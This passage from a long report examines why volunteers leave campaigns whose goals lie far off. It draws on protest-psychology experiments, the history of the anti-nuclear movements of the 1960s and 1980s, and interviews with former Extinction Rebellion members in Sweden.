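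The result for effort fits poorly with the staying condition, which treats effort as a reason to leave. People who have worked hard may stay because they don't want their work to go to waste, or they may have worked hard and stayed because they were more committed in the first place.

The result for time supports the common belief that a distant payoff drives people away, but only over a short range. A resignation is a single event that could have come in any week, and everyone would have known when it happened. Six weeks is also too short to show how people behave after waiting ten years. A disarmament campaigner may hardly care whether a treaty is 20 or 40 years off, even if a protester may care a great deal whether a prime minister goes next month or next year.

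Protesters may also have come to see success as further away because they were losing heart. An experiment by Yip, Thomas and colleagues (2025), reported in *I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again*, gives some reason to suspect this. American supporters of climate action read a short text about either a success or a failure. Those who read about a failure rated the goals in the text as more "abstract and distant", at 45 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33 among those who read about a success.

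The Israeli researchers later tried to change people's sense of progress. In *A novel momentum-based intervention sustains real-life participation in a social movement*, Cohen-Eick, Shuman and colleagues (2026) worked with organizers of the 2023 protests against the government's plans to change the legal system. They randomly divided 1,218 Jewish Israelis, about half of whom had protested before, into four groups. Three groups received videos and posters over a week. The first group's messages described a protest that was growing and getting closer to its goal, the second's appealed to people's identity as democrats, and the third's described the moral harm the plans would do. The fourth group received nothing.

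At the end of that week, the groups did not differ reliably in how many people protested. Two and a half months later, participation had fallen overall, but the odds of protesting were 2.15 times as high in the momentum group as in the group that received nothing. For example, if 10 percent of the group that received nothing had protested, about 19 percent of the momentum group would have. The moral messages had no detectable effect. Participation in the identity group was not clearly higher than in the group that received nothing, or clearly lower than in the momentum group.

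The goal was equally far off for all four groups, so this is evidence about feedback more than about delay. It is also rather weak evidence, because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, many participants dropped out, and the organizers began using momentum messages themselves before the last survey. Between the two surveys, the government also agreed to pause the legislation, so people who had heard that the protest was moving forward then saw it win something. The same message might work much less well in a campaign with no visible progress.

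### After a defeat

Campaigns with distant goals can expect to lose several times before they win. Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, in *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement*, surveyed Australians before and after the 2017 national vote on same-sex marriage, in which 61.6 percent voted yes. Victory united the 420 supporters in the sample. The 419 opponents reacted to defeat in four ways:

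| Group | Response to losing |
|---|---|
| Resigned acceptors | Gave up |
| Moderates | Did less but stayed partly involved |
| Stay-the-course opponents | Renewed their commitment, using the same methods |
| Innovators | Renewed their commitment, using new methods |

Innovators were generally the most willing both to take conventional action and to justify radical action. People's responses depended partly on how strongly they had identified with their side before the vote, how much they had believed in its power, and how angry they were.

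A group may therefore lose members in two ways after a defeat. Some people give up, while others want to try something new and may leave if the group won't. An organizer who sees attendance fall after a lost vote could easily attribute the whole decline to disappointment.

Most of the Australians were probably sympathizers rather than active volunteers, though. Yip and colleagues reanalyzed what appears to be the same survey and found that 453 of the 839 people had taken no action on the issue in the previous six weeks. The vote also settled the question by law, whereas a disarmament group that loses a vote can usually campaign for another.

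Yip and colleagues studied why some people carry on after failing. They distinguished people who act because a cause is part of who they are (internalized motives) from people who act out of guilt or to avoid criticism. In three studies, people with more internalized motives identified more strongly with their movement, and through this were more willing to act. The first two studies, with 186 and 137 people, found no reliable sign that these motives mattered more after failure than after success.

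In the third study, 377 American climate supporters read that either a single United Nations conference or the climate movement as a whole had succeeded or failed. Internalized motives were more strongly linked to identification when people read that the conference had failed than when they read that it had succeeded. For the movement as a whole, success or failure made no reliable difference. The researchers measured these responses minutes after people read a short text, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of setbacks. Still, they suggest that conviction may help people more in getting over a particular lost vote than in coping with a sense that the whole cause is failing.

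### Does a remote danger feel unreal?

People may also find it hard to stay concerned about a distant danger, however the campaign is going. Researchers who hold this view often draw on the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about psychologically distant things. Someone who plans to march next year thinks about standing up for peace, but the night before the march she thinks about which train to catch. A danger that always stays distant might therefore remain a matter of principle and never lead people to take on specific tasks.

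However, the theory doesn't predict that distance makes people less willing to act. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that making a danger seem closer should change what people base their decisions on. In its two experiments, people who focused on climate change as distant relied more on their skepticism when judging the risks, while those who focused on it as close relied more on fear.

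Psychologists also disagree about whether distance makes people think abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested 11,775 people, mostly young adults, in 78 laboratories. Participants thought about close or distant actions and chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of them. For example, making a list could be described as "writing things down" or "getting organized."

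In the original 1998 experiment on time, the average person thinking about the distant future would have answered more abstractly than about 82 percent of those thinking about the near future. In the new study, the figure was about 53 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Distance in space and likelihood had no clear effect, and neither did social distance once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer choices.

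Critics replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive, that some translations changed the meaning of the questions, and that the instructions were weak or confusing. They also reported a reanalysis and a new study that did find an effect of time. Even if the critics are right, these experiments concern how people describe actions, which is only weak evidence about whether a volunteer quits.

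Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people in opinion polls saw climate change as happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably get people to do more.

The review covers the general public, but climate volunteers probably see the danger as at least as close as the public does. If nearly everyone in a group thinks the harm has already begun, its distance can't explain why some of them leave. The findings may not apply to nuclear war or AI, since few people have seen either danger firsthand.

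Volunteers may have more trouble picturing success than danger. *From imagination to activism* links members' ability to imagine a different society to their commitment to costly activism, such as unpaid work and civil disobedience. Identification with the movement and belief in its power mediate this link. A climate group can describe cleaner streets and better trains, but if a campaign against nuclear war succeeds, the world looks much as it did before. It isn't clear how much this affects retention. Having a vision for the future was one of the most common reasons for staying among the Californians, but former volunteers named it about as often (13 of 17) as current ones (14 of 18).

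### Carrying on without results

Some people carry on for years with little to show for it. Some peace activists have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, and some members of Extinction Rebellion have coped with doubts about their impact by being pragmatic. For such people, the social and moral rewards alone outweigh the burdens of volunteering, so it hardly matters when success will come.

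Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025), in *A Unique Motivational Profile for Activists?*, explain this partly by separating efficacy, which is about results, from empowerment, the sense of strength people get from challenging those in power together. People can feel empowered without expecting to win. The distinction draws on Drury and Reicher's research, which found that people who protested against new roads felt stronger whether or not the protest had succeeded.

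In three studies with 1,343 people, Pliskin and colleagues largely found that empowerment and ties to other activists helped predict activists' willingness to act, beyond what identity, anger, efficacy and moral conviction predicted. One sample was 99 Jewish Israelis who opposed the occupation of Palestinian land. They had been active for an average of 11 years in a movement with few achievements and frequent setbacks. But the researchers surveyed people who were still active, so they could not tell whether those who felt less empowered had already left.

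One current volunteer in California was "not hopeful that our effort will be successful" but was hopeful that people would act together. A former volunteer stayed for more than a year after losing hope, possibly out of conviction or friendship.

Some evidence also suggests that conviction does not keep people involved. Fifteen of the 17 former volunteers in California named moral responsibility as a reason they had stayed, compared with 14 of the 18 current ones. In the six-week Israeli study, the factors that usually predict whether someone joins a single protest did not predict who kept going. The same team concluded that identity and morality may prompt people to join but be less suited to keeping them involved.

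That conclusion may go too far. Volunteers may need conviction to tolerate a distant payoff at all, but members of a group, like sympathizers, may differ too little in conviction for it to explain who leaves. Company and a sense of progress may affect which of the committed members stay.

### Small wins

In 1984 the organizational psychologist Karl Weick proposed a way to give people results while the final goal remains distant. He argued that people who think of a problem as enormous become overwhelmed and do better to break it into parts they can deal with. They can then aim for what he called a "small win", a concrete, finished result of moderate importance. One small win may not achieve much, but a series can attract allies and show people what to try next. For example, a disarmament group might persuade its town council to pass a resolution, then ask the local university to end a weapons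 contract.

The evidence that small wins keep volunteers involved is mostly indirect. In Tausch and Becker's study, pride after success made protesters more eager to act again. According to *Social movements and collective behavior*, pride had this effect because it strengthened their belief that action works. One current volunteer in California overcame hopelessness about national politics by working on college campuses. But only four current volunteers mentioned celebrating wins as a reason for staying, compared with five former volunteers.

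A win can also give people a reason to stop. Yip and colleagues describe research in which people told they are doing well on a specific goal conclude that they have done enough and ease off. The same news tends to strengthen their commitment if the goal is large and distant. After the Israeli government paused its legislation in 2023, some people called for the protests to end because they had achieved their aim. So the disarmament group would do well to present the council's resolution as a step toward a treaty.

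Some wins are too small to satisfy volunteers. One former volunteer in California became frustrated with a campaign against leaf blowers, feeling that there were "bigger fish to fry" and that the group should take on corporations. Such a campaign may be easy to win, but it can make volunteers wonder how it relates to the reason they joined.

Groups can also produce wins by changing what counts as one, as Yip and colleagues' climate experiment shows. Readers saw one of two accurate versions of a text about a UN conference. The final agreement acknowledged the need to move away from fossil fuels but contained no commitment to phase them out. The researchers changed only which of these they presented as the campaigners' goal. On a scale from 0 for success to 100 for failure, readers rated the conference at 26 when the goal was the acknowledgment and 82 when it was the commitment.

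A group that needs to keep up morale may do the same thing without meaning to. *Applying the Dynamic Dual Pathway Model of Approach Coping to Collective Action* cites research in which members of organized political groups judged a rally more by whether it built the movement than by whether it influenced the public. That standard is sensible for a new group that needs members, but a group that applies it for ten years could grow steadily and keep most of its volunteers without reducing the risk at all.

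One safeguard is to decide in advance what would count as failure. The disarmament group might aim to have ten members of parliament support a treaty within two years, and agree to change its strategy if fewer than three do. It could still celebrate every council resolution, but if forty councils passed one and no member of parliament changed position, the group would have to try something else.

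## Why did the campaigns against nuclear weapons lose their volunteers?

Campaigns against nuclear weapons drew large crowds around 1960 and again in the early 1980s, but both times most people soon stopped coming. The first decline followed a treaty that many campaigners welcomed as a victory. The second began before the superpowers had agreed to scrap the missiles people were protesting against. Comparing the two declines helps show which of the usual explanations fit the dates.

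### After the test ban treaty

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout over long distances, and by 1959 strontium-90 was showing up in American wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign that grew out of fear of this fallout. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which peace activists conceived in 1957, lobbied politicians and placed newspaper advertisements. The Student Peace Union attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Women Strike for Peace, which started in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities. In Britain, as many as 150,000 people joined the Aldermaston marches at their height, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

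In September 1963 the US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The following spring only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention, and the organization disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem also fell, from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

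The decline was more gradual in some countries. Easter marches against the bomb drew about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 and about half a million in 20 countries by 1964, the year after the test ban treaty. But by the mid-1960s the British groups had declined as well.

Meanwhile, the arms race went on. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads. The treaty had dealt with the fallout in people's milk, the part of the danger they could most easily see, but it did not remove any weapons.

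### The second decline

The movement revived in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine gives three reasons: accidents and leaks at nuclear power plants had renewed people's fears, the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to work on other things, and relations between the superpowers had worsened. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* attributed the American movement's growth mainly to worry that political leaders had stopped negotiating. It counted some 40 new books on nuclear issues due out in a single year.

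In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from about 4,000 national members in 1979 to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s. The Dutch movement brought 550,000 marchers to The Hague in 1983.

These crowds did not last either. CND had shrunk to about 60,000 members by 1990. Kleidman (1994) dates the American freeze campaign from 1979 to 1986. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (1996) draws on surveys of American peace groups in 1988 and 1992, by which time the whole movement was contracting. In 1988, most of the groups were small and had very little money, and a substantial share were less than seven years old.

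Small, new groups can collapse faster than their members lose interest. Simiti cites research by Rickard Sandell which found that activists become more likely to leave when others drop out, especially their friends. Suppose the physics teacher's disarmament group has 12 active members and four leave. The other eight may still care about disarmament, but they now have to pay the meeting room's rent between them. If the group closes, all eight stop volunteering there without having chosen to leave.

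### Checking the explanations against the dates

The two declines had different circumstances, so an explanation that fits one may fail for the other.

| Explanation | After 1963 | In the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Partial victory | Fits. The Student Peace Union collapsed within a year of the treaty. | Comes too late. The treaty that removed the missiles dates from December 1987. |
| Defeat over the missiles | There was no comparable defeat. | Fits some countries. The first missiles reached Britain and West Germany in late 1983, and the Dutch government said yes to its own in 1985. |
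| Reduced tension | Fits. Relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. | Fits roughly. The American and Soviet leaders began meeting in 1985. |
| Psychic numbing, or shutting off one's feelings about the bomb | Does not explain why people lost interest then. | Has the same problem. |

Victory is a good explanation for the loss of volunteers in the 1960s, and a win can also give tired people an acceptable time to stop. A campaign whose main demand was an end to testing got most of what it wanted from the test ban treaty, which many supporters saw as the first step toward abolishing nuclear weapons. According to Peace Magazine, some activists were also exhausted after a decade of campaigning and retreated into private life.

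In the Netherlands, campaigners had more reason to feel defeated. The government agreed in 1985 to station cruise missiles at Woensdrecht, despite years of protest. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned that class of missile, and none ever came to Woensdrecht. A volunteer who left in disappointment in 1986 would have left about a year before the campaign succeeded. Defeat explains the loss of volunteers less well in Britain, where CND was still close to its peak a year after the first missiles arrived.

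Reduced tension looks like the best of these explanations because it fits both declines, but earlier opposition did not always fall when tension eased. Boyer grants that people had some reason to relax after 1963, since fear of nuclear war depends on how likely leaders are to use the weapons as well as on how many they have. However, David Meyer, who studies protest movements, describes a first wave of concern, led by scientists, that began just after the Second World War and ended within a few years, when fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. Public opposition to testing in the late 1950s also fell when tension rose and grew when tension eased.

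These facts are compatible if tension makes nuclear war seem more likely, which gives people a reason to campaign, but can also make disarmament look reckless. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people blame their own government or the other side. In 1982 many Americans thought their leaders were partly to blame.

Politicians can also absorb a movement by taking up its demands. Nepstad, in *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*, notes that activists may stop protesting once they have enough political representation, and cites a study by Meyer of how the freeze campaign ended. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, and a volunteer who had spent two years collecting signatures could reasonably have felt that Congress would now take over.

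Boyer has two further explanations for the calm after 1963. Both involve ideas that may have kept new people from joining but came too late to explain the first losses. The first is that officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, which gave the atom a friendlier image. Nuclear power only gathered momentum in the mid-1960s, though. The second is the theory of deterrence, which holds that each side's ability to destroy the other keeps both from attacking. This implied that large arsenals might even make people safer. The US defense secretary gave his best-known speech on deterrence in 1967, after the Student Peace Union had disbanded.

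### When the newspapers lose interest

The number of magazine articles on nuclear weapons fell sharply after 1963. Tests had moved underground, so there were also fewer mushroom clouds to photograph. The drop in coverage may have led volunteers to leave, but this is difficult to test because editors and the public lost interest at about the same time, and each may have influenced the other.

*The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war that an American television network broadcast in November 1983, gives better evidence of what media attention does. Fiske (1986) reviewed the many studies of its effects in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. For several weeks, people thought about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had watched the film. Their views on nuclear policy did not change, and the White House and Congress did not receive large numbers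 of letters. Some people did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

Publicity therefore seems to recruit people more than it changes their minds. If so, a movement can shrink when the publicity stops even if nobody leaves sooner than before. A hypothetical group that gains 60 volunteers a month while nuclear war is in the news, and loses a tenth of its volunteers each month, levels off at 600. If only ten people a month join after the headlines stop, the group has about 240 volunteers a year later and is still shrinking towards 100, although its retention rate has not changed.

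Convention attendance, march sizes and membership totals show that fewer people took part in both declines, but not whether old volunteers had left or new ones had stopped joining. The distinction matters especially for student groups, which lose a good share of their members to graduation every year. An organizer who responded to the drop by working harder on retention might have been addressing the smaller cause.

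### Were people too frightened to act?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed the public's passivity to "psychic numbing." He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had carried on partly by shutting off their feelings, and he argued that Americans were doing something similar. In his view, people usually take some comfort from the thought that their children or their work will outlive them, but a nuclear war would leave nothing behind. Unable to face this, they deaden their feelings about what they know and go about their business.

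Boyer finds the idea of numbing suggestive but objects that it does not explain why activism changed over time. The bomb was just as horrifying in 1961, when tens of thousands of people marched, as in 1971, when very few did. Boyer makes the same objection to the theory that arms manufacturers and the military lulled the public, since they were powerful throughout. Numbing might still play a part if events make people more or less prone to it, but then the events need more explaining than the numbing.

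Fiske's review of more than 50 studies describes how ordinary Americans thought about nuclear war. In one survey, Pittsburgh residents put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average. Nationally, about 70 percent of people rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. People described nuclear war as total destruction, yet most said they seldom worried about it. About 77 percent supported a nuclear freeze by both sides, but most took no action, not even signing a petition.

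Numbing would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that nothing can be done. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer who has a one in three chance of dying and thinks she can't change the odds. She rarely talks about it and carries on as usual, which some people call brave and others call denial. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, likewise trace inaction to the sense that one person's efforts make no difference. They expect education about the threat to have little effect unless it also makes people feel they can do something.

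Antinuclear activists differed from the public mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens working together could prevent it. They also pictured it in more concrete detail, including burning buildings and dismembered bodies, which suggests that horror doesn't numb people into inactivity.

Lifton's supporters could reply that activists are the few people who have escaped numbing. Surveys can't settle this, because people who have suppressed their fear and people who have none would both tell an interviewer they rarely think about nuclear war. Fiske suspects that researchers who worry about the bomb tend to assume everyone else is worried too, deep down.

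Numbing is a theory about why people never start campaigning. A volunteer who has edited a disarmament newsletter for three years has shown that she can think about nuclear war and keep working. If she quits, it is more likely because she has stopped believing the group can make a difference, since that belief is one of the main things that distinguish activists from other people.

### Leaving the bomb for another cause

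Many of the activists who left the nuclear issue in the 1960s kept protesting, but about something else. After the Vietnam War escalated sharply in February 1965, it dominated the news and took up most of the peace movement's energy. People were dying in Vietnam every week, while nuclear war was still only a possibility. In a 1969 poll that asked Americans to list the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

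The Vietnam War explains the later losses better than the earliest ones, since the Student Peace Union had disbanded months before the escalation. But some activists had already turned to the war by then. In the autumn of 1963, Students for Peace and Disarmament, a group at the University of Wisconsin, abruptly dropped the nuclear issue to organize a rally about Vietnam.

SANE itself shifted its focus from nuclear weapons to the Vietnam War. At a board meeting in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament came ninth on a long agenda that otherwise dealt with Vietnam and related matters. The minutes record that "the Vietnam issue must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended." The leadership then split over how closely to work with radical opponents of the war, and several of SANE's best-known figures left in 1967. In 1969 the organization dropped "Nuclear" from its name. A membership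 survey would count someone who joined in 1958 and was still active in 1969 as retained, even if she had not worked on nuclear weapons for years.

Younger activists also had their own reasons to leave. SANE relied on famous sponsors and access to politicians, and gave its student branch little independence. In 1960, after a senator claimed that communists had infiltrated SANE, it barred them from membership and called itself a "deliberately autocratic organization." The student branch broke away, but students kept campaigning for disarmament through a growing number of independent campus groups, which brought 5,000 students to Washington in February 1962.

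When the treaty took the urgency out of the issue, many of these students moved to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical group that prized close personal relationships and shared decision-making. Its organizers went to live and work in poor neighborhoods, where they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. Todd Gitlin, who had helped lead the 1962 protest as a member of Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, became president of SDS the following year. Two decades later, with fear of nuclear war rising again, he wrote, "I circle back to Tocsin politics." In 1965 he would have looked like a permanent loss to the nuclear cause, but by 1983 his absence had turned out to be temporary.

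Klandermans studied the Dutch peace movement as it shrank in the 1980s. In work published in 1994, he compared "persisters," who stayed, with "shifters," who moved to other movements, and "terminators," who gave up activism. According to Walgrave's summary, commitment generally fell as the movement weakened, but people were more likely to stay if they identified strongly with their local peace group or if their friends and family all supported the movement. Shifters had already been involved in a larger number of other movements.

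That last finding is awkward for organizers, who often look for recruits among people already active elsewhere. The physics teacher may belong only to the disarmament group, while her co-editor also volunteers for a women's shelter and a tenants' union. The co-editor probably knows more about running a campaign. But if the disarmament group starts to struggle, she gives up less by leaving, because she can volunteer for the other two groups instead.

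### The people who stayed for decades

A few people kept campaigning through both declines or long after most volunteers had left. James Downton and Paul Wehr interviewed thirty persistent peace activists in Colorado for *Persistent Pacifism*. The activists thought of themselves as activists, built peace work into their everyday lives and felt a bond with a peace group. They also looked for opportunities to act and had learned to manage criticism, burnout and their other responsibilities.

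Walgrave and Simiti, citing Downton and Wehr's research, report that spouses, children, parents and friends encouraged those who stayed. People who dropped out or moved to other causes had weaker bonds with their peace organizations and more competing responsibilities. Having something nearby to protest against, such as a military base, also helped people stay. A base gives a local group a place and a date to meet, whatever is happening in arms talks between governments.

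The Colorado activists all believed that their actions made a difference and had brought at least modest success. This belief may have kept them going, but long-serving activists also have a strong reason to hold it, because otherwise they would have to conclude that they had wasted twenty years.

Members of the Plowshares movement expect much less. Since 1980 these mostly religious activists have broken into military sites and weapons factories to damage nuclear weapons with hammers, following the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares. Nepstad describes three Dominican nuns, aged 54 to 67, who cut through the fences around a Colorado missile silo in 2002. They struck the silo with household hammers, poured their own blood on it in the shape of a cross, and prayed and sang for almost an hour until soldiers arrived. A court sentenced them to between 30 and 41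 months in prison.

One of them, Carol Gilbert, told the court she had known her little hammer would not stop the missile, but that she "could say to my God, 'This is not in my name.'" Nepstad links this attitude to what the scholar Barbara Epstein calls the politics of moral witness, in which people act because they feel obliged to denounce a wrong, even if they have little hope of ending it. Losing a campaign gives such people no reason to stop, because they never made success a condition for taking part.

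The nuns may have needed their community as well as their faith. Two of them lived at Jonah House, a community that also wrote the press release about their protest. All three belonged to a religious order, which would have spared them many of the duties that keep other people at home. A mother of two with a mortgage could share their beliefs and still be unable to spend three years in prison. Nepstad also compares the American movement with its counterparts in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia, Sweden and Britain. Some struggled on for years, and others held only a few protests. Nepstad attributes this partly to how well activists handled the practical work of building a movement.

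Plowshares is a poor model for a campaign that needs many volunteers. About 200 people had taken part in nearly 80 actions by the time Nepstad wrote. The typical American participant went to prison for one to two years, so the movement attracted only people with extraordinary commitment. Plowshares shows that a group can survive for decades without achieving its goals, but it probably doesn't show that a mass movement could survive in the same way.

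### A danger that outlasted the crowds

Reduced danger is only a partial defence of the people who left in the 1960s. Relations between the superpowers had improved, but both were building more destructive weapons, and a crisis could have undone the improvement in days. It is a stronger defence for the end of the Cold War, when the number of warheads fell rapidly, but the freeze campaign had ended before the 1987 treaty, and many of the Dutch volunteers had also left by then.

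The danger outlasted the Cold War. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the world's stock at about 12,300 warheads in 2025. By 2020 the United States had withdrawn from the 1987 missile treaty, so even the second movement's clearest success proved temporary. The public's sense of the risk stayed relatively low for decades, then rose substantially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

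Most of the professional researchers who studied how people respond to nuclear weapons also moved on to other subjects. Kause and colleagues count a 1992 review by Robert Schatz and Fiske among the last major reviews of this research before their own, which came more than three decades later. They found 256 suitable studies published since the Cold War, but many were one-off projects by people who did not go on to build a shared field.

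Participation in the campaigns against nuclear weapons followed treaties, headlines and rival causes much more closely than it followed the number or power of the weapons. Few causes can claim that failure might kill most of humanity, but the size of the risk was not enough to hold volunteers. Among those who stayed as others left, strong ties to a local group and the support of family and friends mattered more than any special knowledge of how dangerous the weapons were.

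## Why have people left climate protest groups?

March sizes and membership totals show when the campaigns against nuclear weapons shrank, but not why people left. The climate groups that grew after 2018 have lost members recently enough for researchers to find them and ask. The most detailed study is of Extinction Rebellion in Sweden. Former members blamed quarrels, exhaustion and doubts about whether the protests worked, but many who stayed had the same doubts.

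Extinction Rebellion started in 2018 and spread to 79 countries within three years. Its members block roads, occupy public spaces and accept arrest to force governments to respond to climate change. It has no official leaders. Anyone who follows its principles can act in its name, and local groups can plan their own protests.

### Thirteen who stayed and thirteen who left

*Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 current and 13 former members in three Swedish cities, held in the winter and spring of 2022. Current members had to have been active for at least a year, and former members away for at least a year. On average, current members had been involved for 2.5 years, while former members had stayed for 1.4 years and had left 2.1 years before the interview. Three former members still worked on climate change through party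 politics or journalism.

These averages imply that a typical former member joined in the second half of 2018, when the movement was brand new, and left around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A typical current member joined about a year later. Some of the differences between the two groups may therefore be due to when they joined.

The researchers found former members through other activists' contacts, so they probably missed people who had lost touch with everyone. They also learned little about people who leave in the first weeks. *Becoming a climate activist* covers that stage through interviews with 23 people who had joined Extinction Rebellion in Britain or the Netherlands, or an international student climate movement. It notes that even among motivated people who contact a movement, few become active members, so the Swedes who left had already become much more involved than most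 people who make contact.

Eklöf and colleagues asked people to explain a decision they had made at least a year earlier, and some may have since made their accounts neater. A sample of 26 people in one country can't establish how common each reason is. Extinction Rebellion also asks more of its members than most groups do, since 18 of the 26 had taken roles that involved breaking the law. None of them gave the illegality as their only reason for leaving, but people afraid of arrest may never have joined.

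### Reasons that pile up

The interviews turned up six barriers to staying.

| Barrier | What members described |
|---|---|
| Weak ties to the group | Not finding a role, or being much younger than the most active members |
| Conflict | Disputes about tactics, harassment, people who were hard to work with |
| Doubts about impact | Protests that had no specific target and had stopped growing |
| The flat structure | Slow decisions and unofficial leaders |
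| Burnout from activism | Endless tasks, guilt about stepping back, nobody to take over |
| Strain from elsewhere | Illness in the family, pressure at work or university, anxiety about the pandemic |

People seldom had only one of these problems. One former member felt harassed, thought the protests were badly timed and found the group's structure too weak to deal with difficult people. Another was burned out from work and anxious about the pandemic, and "had to start removing things, one by one." Doubts about impact often came with conflict or exhaustion. A group that fixed only the main problem each person named might still have lost them.

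A friendly welcome did not always keep people in the group. One younger member never felt part of the circle of older activists who ran the local group, despite describing them as very welcoming. Another never got a clear picture of the working groups and drifted away without finding anything to do.

Four things helped people stay: close ties to other members, a pragmatic view of what protest can achieve, moral conviction, and ways of managing stress. How much each helped depended on why the person had joined.

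### The same doubts, different conclusions

Extinction Rebellion's main strategy is to get so many people onto the streets that the government has to respond. Some former members stopped believing in this strategy when they saw that the Swedish protests were no longer growing. One thought that protests should have targeted particular political decisions instead of "the system as a whole."

The current members also had doubts, but drew different conclusions from them. Some had stopped treating mass mobilization as the main goal and counted smaller gains, such as raising awareness or getting a previously passive person to act. Others still hoped for mass mobilization but expected it to take a long time, pointing to past movements that had struggled for years before a sudden change. A third group cared less about results because they felt a duty to act regardless.

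A volunteer who expects huge crowds within a year can see fairly soon that they haven't come. Someone who hopes to persuade a few more people each month, or expects a breakthrough at some unknown date, has much less reason to conclude that the group has failed.

Many former members left even though they had several friends in the group and got on well with the others. Eklöf and colleagues attribute this to what those people wanted from the group. One former member said that many people found their social circle in Extinction Rebellion, "but my motivation was nerdier". This person wanted to work out how social movements could save the planet. In terms of Klandermans's model of leaving, the group gave this person company when they had come for results. Friendship may therefore do less to keep volunteers than research on other movements suggests, at least among people who joined mainly to get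 something done. However, people who left because they saw no results may remember caring more about results than they did at the time.

Friends can still help indirectly. Some current members said that discussing strategy with other activists had helped them accept that impact is hard to measure. Eklöf and colleagues suspect that people may also adopt a pragmatic view because they want to keep their friends and keep thinking of themselves as activists. They cite Barr and Drury's warning that this can make a movement stagnate, because people content with small gains have little reason to try new tactics.

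The people who left may have judged the situation better than those who stayed, since the protests had stopped growing. If they start a group with different tactics, the climate movement may gain more than if they had stayed and kept their doubts to themselves.

### Built to recruit within six months

The former member who felt harassed said that Extinction Rebellion was meant to draw in many people quickly, "within 6 months." In this person's view, nobody had planned for it to last for years, so it lacked a proper way to make decisions and deal with conflict.

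This is one person's opinion, and someone who left after a conflict has a reason to blame the way the group handled conflicts. A local member in Sweden may also not have known what the British founders intended. But the history gives the remark some support, because Extinction Rebellion began as one campaign of a small British network called Rising Up! rather than as a separate movement. Extinction Rebellion did have a framework for resolving conflicts and guidelines for the people who were supposed to use it, but former members complained that their local group had nobody skilled enough to use it, or that the quarrel had already gone too far. One local group brought in outside mediators, but too late.

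A campaign expected to last only six months can reasonably do without elections, deputies and trained mediators. People will put up with an unfair decision for a few weeks, but by the second year it may have caused a feud. In Sweden, members argued about whether to hold creative blockades in city centers or more disruptive ones on highways, and they had no agreed way to settle it. One former member said meetings always ended with somebody saying "let's do it this way" and everyone else following.

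The person who made the six-month remark estimated that 95 percent of members were happy with these unofficial leaders, but that a minority could not accept them. The same person thought that having no board or annual meetings was both the best and the hardest thing about the group. Introducing a conventional committee might keep a few people who hate unofficial leaders but lose others who joined to get away from committees. Eklöf and colleagues suggest a compromise, such as clear decision-making procedures or small groups with specific mandates.

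Conflict also drives people out of groups with other structures. In Castiglione and colleagues' interviews with climate volunteers in California, those who had left reported more interpersonal conflict and weaker ties to the community, and also described a lack of sensitivity about race, gender and class.

The expectation of a short campaign also affected how hard people worked. Some former members had joined intending to give everything for a limited time. One had known that activists often burn out but pushed the thought aside because the work was energizing. Another compared the movement to a carnival, which is exhausting if you live in it every day. Current members were more likely to take breaks, and those who took them expected to campaign for decades.

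Extinction Rebellion tries to prevent burnout through what it calls a regenerative culture. Meetings start with everyone saying how they are and how busy they are, and members can turn down tasks or do less for a while. One current member, who easily felt ashamed of having taken on too much, found it comforting that the others did not blame them for saying so.

Most of the praise for these practices came from people who had stayed, so it doesn't show that the practices kept them there. In a companion study of how members coped with their feelings about climate change, Eklöf (2026) reports that former members had known about the norm of balancing action with rest, but strong guilt and responsibility upset that balance. According to Eklöf, this led to exhaustion and long absences from the group. The people most at risk of burnout may therefore be the least able to rest even when they have permission,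 which fits research on guilt in other movements.

### When the meetings stopped

The pandemic was the final reason some members left. In-person meetings ended and working groups dissolved, which made activism harder and much lonelier.

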